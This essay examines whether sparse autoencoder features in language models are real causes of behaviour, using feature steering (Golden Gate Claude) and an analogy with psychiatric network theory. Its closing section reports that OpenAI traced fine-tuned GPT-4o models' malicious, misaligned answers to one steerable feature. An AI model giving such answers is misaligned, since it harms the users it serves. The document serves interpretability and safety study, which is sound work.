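# Are sparse features causes of a language model's behaviour or summaries of it?

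## Sparse features and what it means to cause something

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists in a series of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The numbers in between determine what the model writes, but a person can interpret almost none of them individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to rewrite those numbers as a few active entries from a very large list. Researchers call the entries features and label many of them with concepts such as a bridge, an error in code, or insincere praise. Safety researchers now read features and also turn them up or switch them off to change how a model behaves. How far anyone should trust such a fix depends partly on whether a feature is something the model computes with or a convenient description of activity whose causes lie elsewhere. Psychiatry has a similar, older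 dispute over whether a disorder such as depression is a hidden cause of its symptoms or a set of symptoms that cause one another.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million features on activity from the middle of the model. The bridge feature's strongest activations are nearly all for references to the bridge, and its weaker ones are for similar bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It was, on average, the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

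The team then held this feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put the altered model online for a day. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car eager to cross on a foggy day.

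So Anthropic had found a way to push a model towards one subject. This doesn't establish that the feature is Sonnet's idea of the bridge, or that Sonnet relies on it whenever it writes about San Francisco. The demonstration put the model into a state far outside anything in the recorded data, and it is not obvious what we can learn from that state about ordinary ones. To work that out, we need some detail about how an SAE works, and a definition of "cause".

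### Activations, directions and superposition

For each token (a word or part of a word) and at each layer, a language model holds a vector h of d numbers, its activation at that point. In current designs, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe two findings that motivated SAEs. The first is that activations hold much information that a simple calculation can recover, such as a word's part of speech. The second is that single neurons tend to respond to mixtures of concepts, so inspecting them one at a time does not reveal that information.

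A direction assigns a fixed weight to each of the d numbers in h. If h had only two numbers, the direction (1, 0) would pick out the first, and (1, 1)/√2 would weight both equally. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, so that the component of h along the "bridge" direction reflects how prominent the bridge is in the text. On this view, we shouldn't expect each of the d numbers to have a meaning by itself.

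Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, and a large model plausibly represents far more than d concepts. A high-dimensional space has room for enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap a little, a strong presence of one concept registers faintly as a presence of others. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are present together, which is usually the case, since a sentence about a bridge is rarely also about tax law. The same observation motivates the SAE, because if a single text contains only a few of the vast number of concepts in a corpus, a good rewriting of one activation should need only a few entries.

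*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that even if both hypotheses are true, a particular SAE may not find the right directions.

### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and computes m numbers from it, where m is usually much larger than d:

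z = s(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row for each feature, b_enc is a list of offsets, and s is a function that leaves most of the results at zero. In the Sonnet SAE, s replaces every negative number with zero. Another common version, TopK, keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

reconstruction = b + Dz

The matrix D has one column for each feature. Column D_i is the decoder direction of feature i, and it is the same on every input. The reconstruction is b + z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + … + z_m D_m, and nearly every term in this sum is zero. In Sonnet, for example, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. A sparse feature is a pair made up of a value z_i, which varies with the input, and the fixed direction D_i. All m features together make up the dictionary.

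The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original. The part the features miss is the reconstruction error,

e = h − (b + Dz)

so that h = b + Dz + e holds exactly, by definition. Sonnet's SAEs accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, which can leave a remainder too large to ignore.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small on average over a large sample of activations:

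‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i ‖D_i‖

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The right-hand term makes z sparse by penalising active features, weighted by a λ that the researcher picks. TopK versions omit this penalty because k already limits the number of active features. The penalty includes the length of D_i because otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every z_i and doubling every D_i.

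This objective rewards a short and accurate rewriting of h. It doesn't take into account the model's output or what later layers do with h. Successful training therefore doesn't show that the model uses the entries as variables, which would be a further discovery about the model.

The encoder and decoder also run in opposite directions. The encoder computes z from h, so z depends on h. The decoder writes h as a sum of features, as if the features had produced it. Neither step is part of the model, and Sonnet answers questions with no SAE attached. If a researcher attaches an encoder and changes the bridge entry in z without feeding the result back into the model, nothing in Sonnet changes. For the features to produce h as the decoder describes, the model's earlier layers would have to compute how much "bridge" the text contains and write that amount into h along D_i. They may well do so,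 but the equations would fit just as well if z were a compact summary of activity with a different origin. Similarly, one can write atmospheric pressure as a multiple of a barometer's reading plus a small error, even though the barometer doesn't cause the pressure.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the features that researchers look for to subatomic particles, unseen entities that scientists posit to explain what they can see. The comparison suits SAEs, as long as each dictionary is treated as a hypothesis about which features exist.

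### Steering and ablation

z is not part of the running model, so any experiment on a feature has to edit h. Steering adds a multiple of a direction D_i to h while the model runs, giving h' = h + αD_i, where the experimenter chooses α. Ablation sets a feature's value to zero, or to a reference value such as its average over some set of texts.

Write z' for the list of feature values after the edit. There are two ways of putting it back into the model. The crude way is to replace h with b + Dz', which throws away the reconstruction error along with the old value of the feature. The other keeps the error:

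h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' − z)

If the experimenter edits nothing, so that z' = z, the error-preserving formula returns h exactly. The crude replacement returns b + Dz, so the model's behaviour may change even though no feature was edited. An experiment that uses the crude replacement therefore mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction error. If only feature i changes, the error-preserving formula simplifies to h' = h + (z'_i − z_i)D_i. Ablating the feature to zero then means subtracting z_i D_i, and holding it at a fixed value c means steering along D_i by c − z_i.

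Templeton and colleagues used the error-preserving version at every token position. They usually had to set a feature beyond the range it had shown on the SAE's training data to get interesting results. They worked mostly between −10 and 10 times the recorded maximum; at around 100 times, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly. This encoder cannot output negative values, so no text could produce the negative settings. The team suspected that extreme settings were necessary because a feature normally acts together with several related ones, and they were changing only one.

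Editing one entry of the list can also change others. If an experimenter adds αD_i to h and runs the encoder again, the input to s for another feature j shifts by α times the inner product of row j of W_enc with D_i. These products would be zero if the directions were exactly at right angles and the encoder's rows lined up with them. Under superposition, many are small but not zero, and the shift can still be large if α is large.

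### What a selective intervention is

A long-standing idea about causation is that changing a cause in the right way changes its effect. In the modern interventionist account associated with James Woodward, X causes Y if some selective intervention on X would change Y. The standard example of why the intervention must be selective is a barometer.

A barometer's reading falls before a storm because falling atmospheric pressure causes both. Seeing a low reading is therefore good reason to expect a storm, but forcing the needle down is not, because the reading has no influence on the storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do( ) around a value that somebody has set rather than observed. The probability of a storm given an observed low reading, P(storm | reading = low), differs from P(storm), whereas P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

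Woodward's conditions specify what setting a value has to involve. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives, an intervention on X with respect to Y must meet four:

1. The intervention alone fixes X. A clamp on the needle does this, since the pressure can no longer move it.
2. The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Someone who brought the needle down by lowering the pressure of the whole atmosphere might well bring on a storm, but by way of the air. The encyclopedia's own example is a useless drug whose administration helps patients through the placebo effect.
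3. The intervention does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. If an experimenter watches the pressure and sets the needle low whenever the pressure is low, storms will keep following the needle.
4. The intervention leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through X.

A selective intervention changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. The account does not reduce causation to something simpler, because its conditions are themselves about causes, but it shows how experimenters can use some causal knowledge to gain more. Precise control over a language model does not guarantee that an intervention is selective. Researchers can set any number in the network to any value and repeat the run exactly, but steering, for example, can still affect the outcome through variables other than the one being tested.

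If X is the reading z_i, steering fails the second condition, because it changes the reading by changing h, and h affects the output without passing through the encoder. This is like lowering a barometer's needle by changing the atmosphere. X should therefore be something in the model, namely the contribution z_i D_i that the dictionary attributes to the feature within h. The error-preserving edit then meets the conditions fairly well. Holding the feature at a constant value makes its contribution independent of the input, as the first and third conditions require. Keeping e and the other terms of the sum unchanged is an attempt to meet the fourth.

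The second condition is still a problem. Later layers respond to h as a whole and need not divide it up the way the dictionary does. Because the dictionary has more features than h has dimensions, the same h can be written as a sum of decoder directions in many ways, and the encoder selects one of them. If D_i overlaps with directions that matter to later layers for other reasons, part of the edit's effect travels through those directions. The experimenter has changed the output by changing h, but the effect may not have gone through the variable named on the label.

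### Three things "the feature is real" can mean

Researchers' wording often leaves unclear how much they are asserting. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the verbs in 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models with the experiments behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported, which they attribute more to unsettled terminology than to bad results. For sparse features, it helps to distinguish and name three claims.

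The control claim is that moving activations along the feature's direction, D_i, changes the model's outputs in some regular way. Golden Gate Claude shows this for one direction at one rather extreme strength. Experiments can test the claim directly, and a careful experiment compares the effect with that of moving activations equally far in random directions. The claim is only about D_i, so confirming it doesn't establish when z_i is high.

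The label claim is that the words attached to a feature name what it does. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for an internal component of a model and for the thing in the world that the component represents, such as the bridge itself. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content, and a label claim asserts that a given vehicle has a given content. The usual evidence is a collection of texts on which the feature is active. For the bridge feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand such texts from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Texts with strong activations scored high, and those with weak activations scored much lower. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the median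 text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure, and likens the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour and that very weak ones mean little. That is a reasonable defence of the label for the feature's strongest activations, but it leaves the rest without a description.

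What a feature responds to is also distinct from what it does. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function, so they paired their example texts with steering. One feature was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in English prose, so it looked like a detector of errors in code. They had evidence about its effects only after they held its activation high on a correct program and the model produced an error message.

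The use claim is that the unedited model uses this variable when it produces the behaviour. Of the three claims, only this one would make a feature a cause of the model's ordinary behaviour, and a successful edit does not establish it. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with a toy model, adapting a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. The toy model's activation is three numbers, (h_1, h_2, h_3), and its output is h_2 + h_3. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and the output 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and 0. The first number differs between A and B but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs. The difference between the unedited outputs therefore comes entirely from the third number.

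The activations for A and B differ by √2 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Adding that amount of v to B's activation changes it to (1, 1, 0), which gives an output of 1, the same as A's. The last number, the only one that made a difference in the unedited model, has not changed. The edit works by using information from a number that doesn't affect the output to change one that is normally inactive. A feature with this direction would pass a test of the control claim, and it would even earn a plausible label because its reading would be high on A and zero on B, but the use claim would still be false. Lamsiyah and colleagues present this case as a possibility and do not suggest that trained SAEs generally behave this way, but it shows that a successful edit does not establish how the unedited model works.

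Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for steering in general. A direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests is a control handle on refusal. To show that the model has a refusal variable, the direction would also need to keep its effect on new kinds of text, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, and fit with the rest of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a corresponding standard to explanations. An explanation may reproduce a model's outputs through intermediate steps that differ from the model's own, and they count it as faithful only to the extent that the steps match.

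Failed edits are no easier to interpret. A model may carry the same information along several pathways, so removing a feature it uses can leave the output unchanged because the other pathways compensate. An ablation that has no effect on the output is therefore evidence against the model using the feature only if the experimenter has reason to think no other pathway was available.

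## The dispute over mental disorders: hidden common causes or interacting symptoms

Psychiatrists, too, have no agreed explanation for why certain symptoms occur together. Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a person has major depression if at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, are present nearly every day for two weeks. The other seven are changes in weight, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowness, fatigue, guilt or worthlessness, poor concentration, and thoughts of death. People with some of these symptoms are much more likely than others to have the rest. Depression might be a hidden condition that causes all nine. The symptoms might instead cause one another, in which case "depression" is a name for the state they sustain. Or the word might just be a convenient summary of how many symptoms a person has. The same three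 views are possible for sparse features, and psychologists have spent longer than language model researchers working out what each view implies.

### The common cause model

A clear example of a hidden cause comes from general medicine. In *A network theory of mental disorders*, Denny Borsboom (2017) describes a patient who coughs up blood, has chest pain and is short of breath. A doctor who suspects a lung tumour can look for one with a scan, which doesn't rely on the symptoms. If there is a tumour, it explains why three different complaints appeared together, and destroying it should relieve all three.

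Psychiatry has had at least one success of this kind. General paralysis of the insane turned out to be an effect of syphilis, and killing the bacterium in time prevents or cures the symptoms. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis (2019), in *Brain disorders?*, consider this the most famous case in which biology explained a psychiatric condition. For most other disorders, researchers have found many biological correlates but no single agent that causes the symptoms. De Boer, de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, cite a meta-analysis of 73 candidate biomarkers for obsessive-compulsive disorder, none of which was sensitive or specific enough.

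The common cause model expresses the tumour's role as an equation:

x_i = λ_i η + error_i

Here x_i is the severity of symptom i and η (eta) is the hidden variable. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how much x_i rises on average when η rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the symptom. In the standard model, the errors are unrelated to η and to one another, so the symptoms are correlated only because η affects them all.

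Suppose that η and every symptom have a variance of one. The correlation between symptoms i and j, written r_ij, is then λ_i λ_j, so loadings of 0.8 for low mood and 0.5 for insomnia imply a correlation of 0.4. Among people with the same η, only the errors vary, and the symptoms are uncorrelated. This is called local independence. Nobody can observe η, but we can still test the model. For any four symptoms, it implies that r_12 r_34 must equal r_13 r_24, because both products equal λ_1 λ_2 λ_3 λ_4.

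The SAE decoder has the same form, with many hidden variables instead of one. In h = b + Dz + e, each of the d numbers in the activation is a weighted sum of feature values plus an offset and an error, and the entries of D are the loadings. The two models differ in that SAE training rewards a small error and few active features and does not require local independence. But anyone who takes the decoder equation to explain where activations come from is reading it the way psychologists read the common cause model.

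### What the model commits its users to

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that psychologists' ordinary use of latent (hidden) variable models assumes that a variable like η exists independently of the measurements. They held that this use is inconsistent with treating η as a calculating device that has no counterpart in the world.

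Part of their argument is that an intelligence test can rank people wrongly only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. Suppose John gets a higher weighted score than Jane. The statistical theory allows that Jane may still be more intelligent, and can even give a probability for it. If intelligence were just the weighted score, John would be more intelligent by definition.

When testers give people different questions and place everyone on a common scale, they rely on the claim that the questions all measure a single ability. That claim would make no sense if the hidden variable were nothing more than the score, because a test with questions a and b would then measure a different variable from a test with questions b and c.

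Borsboom and colleagues accept that the model is useful for compressing data, but point out that if it is only a tool for compression, there is no principled reason to prefer its weights to any others. They concede that they have shown only that realism is the natural reading of the practice, and that a determined opponent might find another. They also hold that a good fit does not prove that the hidden variable exists. Their argument establishes that a user of the model has assumed the variable exists, and that assumption may be false.

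The point about mistakes also applies to SAEs. A researcher who says that a dictionary missed a concept, or split one concept into two, assumes that the language model contains a right answer that the dictionary got wrong. Someone who regards features purely as convenient descriptions can say that one dictionary is more useful than another, but not that it is more correct.

The 2003 paper also restricts the kind of cause that η can be. Psychologists usually fit the model to many people, each tested once. Such data can support the claim that differences in η between people cause differences in their scores, but they can't establish what produces any one person's answers. For example, the evidence for "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" is a comparison of Einstein with other people, not a study of how his mind works. We can make the equivalent claim about Einstein's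 height, because we know how to change it. If we give him platform shoes, he can reach the same shelves as a taller person. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this, and a model that fits a population may not fit most of the individuals in it.

Naftali Weinberger, a philosopher, objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the objection with showing how much the models assume. This matters in practice because clinicians treat one person at a time. Researchers who train SAEs have an advantage because their data come from one language model processing many texts, so a feature describes variation within the system they want to understand.

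### Symptoms that cause one another

The 2003 paper noted in a footnote that people had neglected the question of which kind of model suits the relation between a mental disorder and its diagnostic criteria. Borsboom took up the question in *Psychometric perspectives on diagnostic systems* (2008), which distinguishes four views. A disorder could be a convenient grouping of symptoms, a hidden category to which a person either belongs or doesn't, a hidden dimension on which people differ by degree, or a system of symptoms that affect one another. A hidden category or dimension would be a common cause of the symptoms. In *Comorbidity* (2010), Cramer, Waldorp and colleagues developed the idea of interacting symptoms into what psychologists now call the network approach.

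Critics of common cause models began with the assumption of local independence. If depression causes both insomnia and fatigue, and neither symptom affects the other, the two should be unrelated among people who are equally depressed. But people who don't sleep get tired. Constant worry likewise makes it hard to concentrate on anything else, so it seems unnecessary to suppose that a disorder causes the worry and the poor concentration separately. Symptoms can also cause one another in a loop. Fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, which leads to worry and a sense of inferiority, which keep the person awake and make the fatigue worse. Standard common cause models can't represent such a loop, because all their arrows point from the hidden variable to the symptoms.

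Borsboom explains the links between symptoms by the interventionist standard from the previous section, on which insomnia causes fatigue if an intervention that changed insomnia would change the probability of fatigue. A link can work through other processes, as sleep loss presumably causes fatigue through the body's regulation of sleep. Network theorists accept this, and deny only that the two symptoms are associated because a disorder causes both.

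The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a disorder can outlast whatever set it off. A toy example shows how. Take three symptoms, insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration, and suppose that each is present tomorrow if

stress + w × (number of the other two symptoms present today) ≥ 1

where w is the strength of the links. A bereavement raises stress to 1, which is enough to bring on all three symptoms. Stress then falls back to 0. If the links are weak, say w = 0.3, each symptom receives only 0.6 from the other two, and all three are gone the next day. If w = 0.6, each receives 1.2. The symptoms now persist indefinitely, although nothing outside the network is causing them any more.

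Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis, and Borsboom's 2017 theory makes it part of the definition of a mental disorder. On that account, normal grief can look exactly like major depression for a while, but it fades because the links between symptoms are weak. Post-traumatic stress disorder, by contrast, continues long after the trauma. The theory classes a person with strong links and no current symptoms as vulnerable rather than healthy, because a modest shock could push the network into its other stable state.

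The network approach also gives a different account of comorbidity, the presence of two or more disorders in one person. Cramer and colleagues report that about 45 per cent of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder receive a further diagnosis. Under a common cause model, this happens because the hidden variables behind the disorders are correlated, or because a more general disorder causes both. Under a network model, it can happen because disorders share symptoms. Insomnia that begins with post-traumatic stress disorder may cause fatigue and poor concentration, which are also symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety disorder. Cramer and colleagues call these shared symptoms "bridge symptoms". If they are right, some comorbidity is inevitable, even with better diagnostic tests.

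They tested this on data from a large American survey, comparing three statistical models of depression and anxiety symptoms. A model with links between pairs of symptoms, in which the two disorders connected only through the bridge symptoms, did better than a model with no links and one with more complicated interactions. They took this only as a sign that the hypothesis was viable, and they did not include a common cause model in the comparison. In *The Small World of Psychopathology*, Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011) later simulated symptom networks for major depression and generalised anxiety, and reproduced population statistics for both. The simulations show that interacting symptoms could produce the observed patterns, but not that they do.

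If the theory is true, it would also explain why the search for a biological common cause has gone badly. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis argue that many of the links between symptoms depend on what a person's thoughts are about and on the society around them. Heroin dependence, for example, leads to trouble with the police only where heroin is illegal. De Boer and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which excessive gambling leads to debt because casinos take money. Studying the gambler's brain would not reveal that link without information about the casino.

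### The composite

Network theory and the common cause model agree that there is a causal explanation for why symptoms cluster. A composite doesn't need one. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers might calculate from someone's income, education and neighbourhood:

status = γ_1 × income + γ_2 × education + γ_3 × neighbourhood

where each γ (gamma) is a weight that the researcher chooses or estimates. Compared with the common cause equation, the dependence runs the other way. A pay rise increases a person's status; the status does not increase first and bring about the pay rise. As Borsboom and colleagues explained in 2003, a composite like this can be a good predictor of health, and one can test whether it predicts health as a single variable. None of this requires status to exist apart from the things that go into it.

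A composite also differs from a network, which depends on links between symptoms. The formula for a composite would still give everyone a number if income, education and neighbourhood were entirely unrelated. Cramer and colleagues describe symptoms in a network as parts of the disorder, not measurements of it. A disorder in this sense is a state that a system can get stuck in, and we could not learn from a list of weights how the system got there or how to get it out.

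The total score on a depression questionnaire is a composite whichever theory is true. It is also an imperfect estimate of a hidden variable if the symptoms have a common cause, or a rough measure of how much of the network is active if they form a network. An SAE's feature values are composites too. The encoder computes them from h, much as one computes status from income and education, whether or not they also correspond to causes inside the language model.

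An intervention can change a composite only by changing its components. Raising a person's socioeconomic status, for example, requires changing their income, education or neighbourhood, and the effect on their health may depend on which of these changes. The effect of status on health may therefore have no single value.

### Objections to the network theory

Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen, in *Don't blame the model* (2018), dispute network theorists' usual claim that common cause models suit medical diseases but are unrealistic for mental disorders. They argue that nothing about common cause models makes them unsuitable for mental disorders, that the claim oversimplifies medicine, and that there is no clear boundary between common cause models and network models. In lung cancer, for example, a tumour causes breathlessness, but breathlessness can disturb sleep and lost sleep causes fatigue,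 so a disease with an undoubted common cause can also have interacting symptoms.

One can see why the boundary is unclear by putting both kinds of influence into one equation:

x_i = λ_i η + Σ_j w_ij x_j + error_i

where w_ij is the effect of symptom j on symptom i, and the sum runs over the other symptoms. If every w_ij is zero, this is the common cause model. If every λ_i is zero, it is a simple network model. Most of the possibilities lie in between. Network theorists have a partial answer, which is that they were objecting to the strict statistical model. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often believe in both a hidden disorder and direct links, and observe that the statistical version can tolerate only a few such links before the common cause stops explaining most of the correlations. Borsboom's theory, for its part, allows influences from outside the network, including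 inflammation and abnormal brain function. An outside influence that acted on every symptom would be hard to distinguish from η.

Bringmann and Eronen think the contrast between dynamic and static models is more important. A static model describes how symptoms correlate at one time, and a dynamic model describes how they change. The toy network above is dynamic and predicts hysteresis, which the basic common cause equation cannot do because it has no time variable. But a common cause model could also be dynamic, with η itself getting stuck at a high value, so the persistence of a disorder would fit either account.

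Jayawickreme, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019), in *Network models can help focus research on the role of culture*, defend latent variables on related grounds. They agree that cross-cultural research using latent variable models led to a futile search for universal biological causes, but they don't think the models made this inevitable. A hidden common cause could be social or psychological, so the failure to find a biomarker for depression counts against a common cause in the brain much more than against common causes in general.

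A separate dispute concerned whether the networks that researchers estimate from data replicate. Researchers usually link two symptoms if they remain associated after controlling for all the others. In 2017 Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger published what they described as evidence that symptom networks have limited replicability. Borsboom and several colleagues reanalysed the evidence in a reply whose title began "False alarm?", and Forbes and colleagues responded that there was further evidence of limited replicability and also of limited usefulness. The dispute matters for selecting a patient's treatment from an estimated network, because a link that appears in one sample but not the next is a poor guide. It matters less for the theory that symptoms interact, because they could do so even if current methods recover the links badly, and a perfectly replicable pattern of associations could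 still come from a common cause.

De Boer and colleagues make this separation between network theory and network analysis explicit. An estimated network depends on choices such as the threshold for counting a link. Most studies use data collected from many people at one time, and these may not describe what happens within any one person. Common cause and network models can also fit the same data equally well. They conclude that network analysis alone cannot support the theory's causal claims. They also give little weight to the argument that links such as the one from insomnia to fatigue make sense, because people's intuitions about causes are often unreliable.

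A more general complaint is that networks describe disorders without explaining them. A diagram of nine symptoms and the associations between them might seem to restate what psychiatrists already knew. *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* replies that if fatigue, poor concentration, worry and sleeplessness reinforce one another, this explains why they cluster, and no underlying pathology is necessary. The reply is correct if the links are causal. Associations alone would not explain the clustering, but causal links would, and if they were strong enough they would also explain why the symptoms persist.

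Critics can make the same complaint about common causes. In *Common problems of factors models in psychopathology research*, the psychologist Eiko Fried asks what the "externalizing" factor, a hidden variable that many researchers extract from symptom data, corresponds to in the world and how it causes symptoms to occur together. Both questions have good answers for a tumour. Someone who has only a fitted factor has named the pattern of correlations but still has to find what produces it.

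### What treatment can reveal

Treatment seems a more promising source of evidence than correlations because it is an intervention. Under the common cause model, if a treatment works only by lowering η by an amount Δ, each symptom falls on average by λ_i Δ. With the loadings above, any such treatment should improve low mood by 0.8 for every 0.5 that it improves insomnia. Penicillin for syphilis is the standard example, because it acts on the cause and relieves a broad range of symptoms.

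Network theory allows for three types of treatment, which Borsboom illustrates with a drug user who believes that other people can hear his thoughts. This delusion keeps him at home, and his isolation helps to sustain it. Antipsychotic medication may suppress the delusion, which is a symptom. Getting him to stop using drugs removes an outside trigger. Cognitive behavioural therapy may weaken the link between the delusion and his isolation by teaching him to cope with the delusion.

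In the toy network, the effect of treating one symptom depends heavily on the strength of the links. Suppose that all three symptoms are present, w is 0.6, and a treatment suppresses insomnia for a single day. Fatigue and poor concentration now receive only 0.6 each, so they disappear the next day. Insomnia returns that day, because both of the others were present the day before, but it disappears a day later and the episode is over. If w is 1.1, however, fatigue and poor concentration can keep each other going, so insomnia returns and the treatment has no lasting effect. Borsboom accordingly expects that successful treatment will usually need to weaken links as well as suppress symptoms. The toy network also gives another reason for caution about failed interventions, because insomnia was a cause of the other two symptoms in both cases, even though suppressing it had no lasting effect in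 the second.

To study these effects in patients, Blanken and colleagues introduced network intervention analysis in 2019 and demonstrated it on people with both insomnia and depression. The method adds the therapy to the network of symptoms as another item and estimates the network repeatedly as therapy goes on. Researchers can then look at which symptoms are associated with the therapy directly, which are associated with it only through other symptoms, and in what order the changes appear. Network theorists would expect a therapy for insomnia to improve sleep first and mood later, with the therapy linked to mood through sleep.

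A symptom-specific effect is evidence against the simplest common cause account, in which treatment changes only η and every symptom improves in proportion to its loading. There could still be a common cause, since cough medicine can relieve a lung cancer patient's cough without changing the tumour. Improvement that spreads from one symptom to others is more informative, because relieving the cough should not improve the tumour's other direct effects. But inferring that the symptoms interact requires that the treatment affected the others only through the symptom it targeted. Therapy for insomnia may also give a person hope, a daily routine and regular contact with a therapist, any of which could improve their mood directly.

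Eronen has argued that psychological interventions are rarely selective: they usually change several things at once. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. De Boer and colleagues apply the same concern to symptom networks. In their example, researchers want to know whether taking medication stabilises mood, so they enrol patients in a peer support group that might motivate them to take it. The group may also lead to friendships and worthwhile activities, so a steadier mood would not show that the medication was responsible.

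More careful experiments would solve only part of the problem. De Boer and colleagues point out that low mood and loss of pleasure may overlap in meaning, in which case no intervention could change one without changing the other. An intervention is also supposed to put a variable under the experimenter's sole control, but in a feedback loop, a change in insomnia has effects that in turn alter insomnia. And unless researchers have measured every relevant cause, two symptoms that seem to affect each other may share a cause that was not measured.

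Researchers avoid some of these difficulties with a language model because they can control it exactly. They still have the problem that two decoder directions overlap if they aren't at right angles, rather as low mood and loss of pleasure do.

### The state of the debate

The network approach has grown quickly since 2008. *The network approach to psychopathology* (Robinaugh, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 363 articles from the approach's first decade and recommended that researchers focus on finding robust phenomena and building formal theories to explain them. This suggests that the field had more estimated networks than explanations.

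In *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, Schumacher and Kriston (2026) describe the evidence for the theory as rather mixed. They report that there is still no good evidence that strongly connected symptoms are especially important, or that symptom networks become less connected when treatment succeeds. Both ideas are central to the theory's advice on treatment.

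Schumacher and Kriston also surveyed 257 clinicians, mostly psychotherapists in Germany, who rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The clinicians broadly accepted network theory's description of disorders (average 1.4) and rejected the statement that most symptoms have little effect on one another (−1.7). They were divided on whether most symptoms share an underlying cause (−0.1), but agreed that treatment should target the underlying cause of the disorder (1.5). Seven in ten had never heard of network theory before the survey, but about as many had a background in cognitive behavioural therapy, which already aims to break links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about what disorders are, though they do suggest that clinicians see no contradiction in believing in both interacting symptoms and underlying causes.

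Network theorists have widened their idea of a symptom. Borsboom's 2017 theory took its components from the diagnostic manuals, which he acknowledged was a strict simplification. *Transdiagnostic Network Mapping of Psychopathology in Daily Life*, a 2025 research protocol, allows any biological, psychological or social element that helps maintain a disorder, including emotions, habits and circumstances. The broader definition makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a researcher who finds an important cause outside the network can add it.

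Hybrid models have existed for nearly as long as the dispute. *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010), a commentary on the paper by Cramer and colleagues, proposed adding latent causes to their networks. In 2017 Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom published a statistical framework that combines latent variables with networks. In one kind of hybrid, a common cause explains part of the correlation between symptoms and direct links explain the rest, as in the combined equation above. In another, each hidden variable has its own group of symptoms, and the hidden variables form a network in which they act on one another. Many statisticians now treat latent variables and networks as complementary tools.

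The disagreement about causes extends to the general factor of psychopathology, or p factor, which is a statistical summary of how all mental health symptoms tend to occur together. Aristodemou and colleagues (2023) describe two interpretations: the p factor may reflect a single cause that underlies every symptom, or it may result from symptoms strengthening one another as a person develops. In the second case, the p factor summarises that process but does not cause the symptoms.

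The answer may well differ between disorders. The symptoms of general paralysis had a common cause, syphilis bacteria, which doctors could kill. Borsboom expects network theory to work best for conditions with a fairly clear onset, such as panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and is less sure about conditions that develop slowly, such as autism. For depression, the combined equation turns the dispute into a question of how large the loadings are compared with the links, but nobody yet has interventions selective enough to measure them.

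## The case that features are causes

Some researchers believe they have found a hidden variable in language models that produces a whole family of behaviours. OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to many kinds of ordinary questions, and traced much of this behaviour to one sparse feature. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) concludes from steering experiments that the feature "plays a causal role in misaligned behavior".

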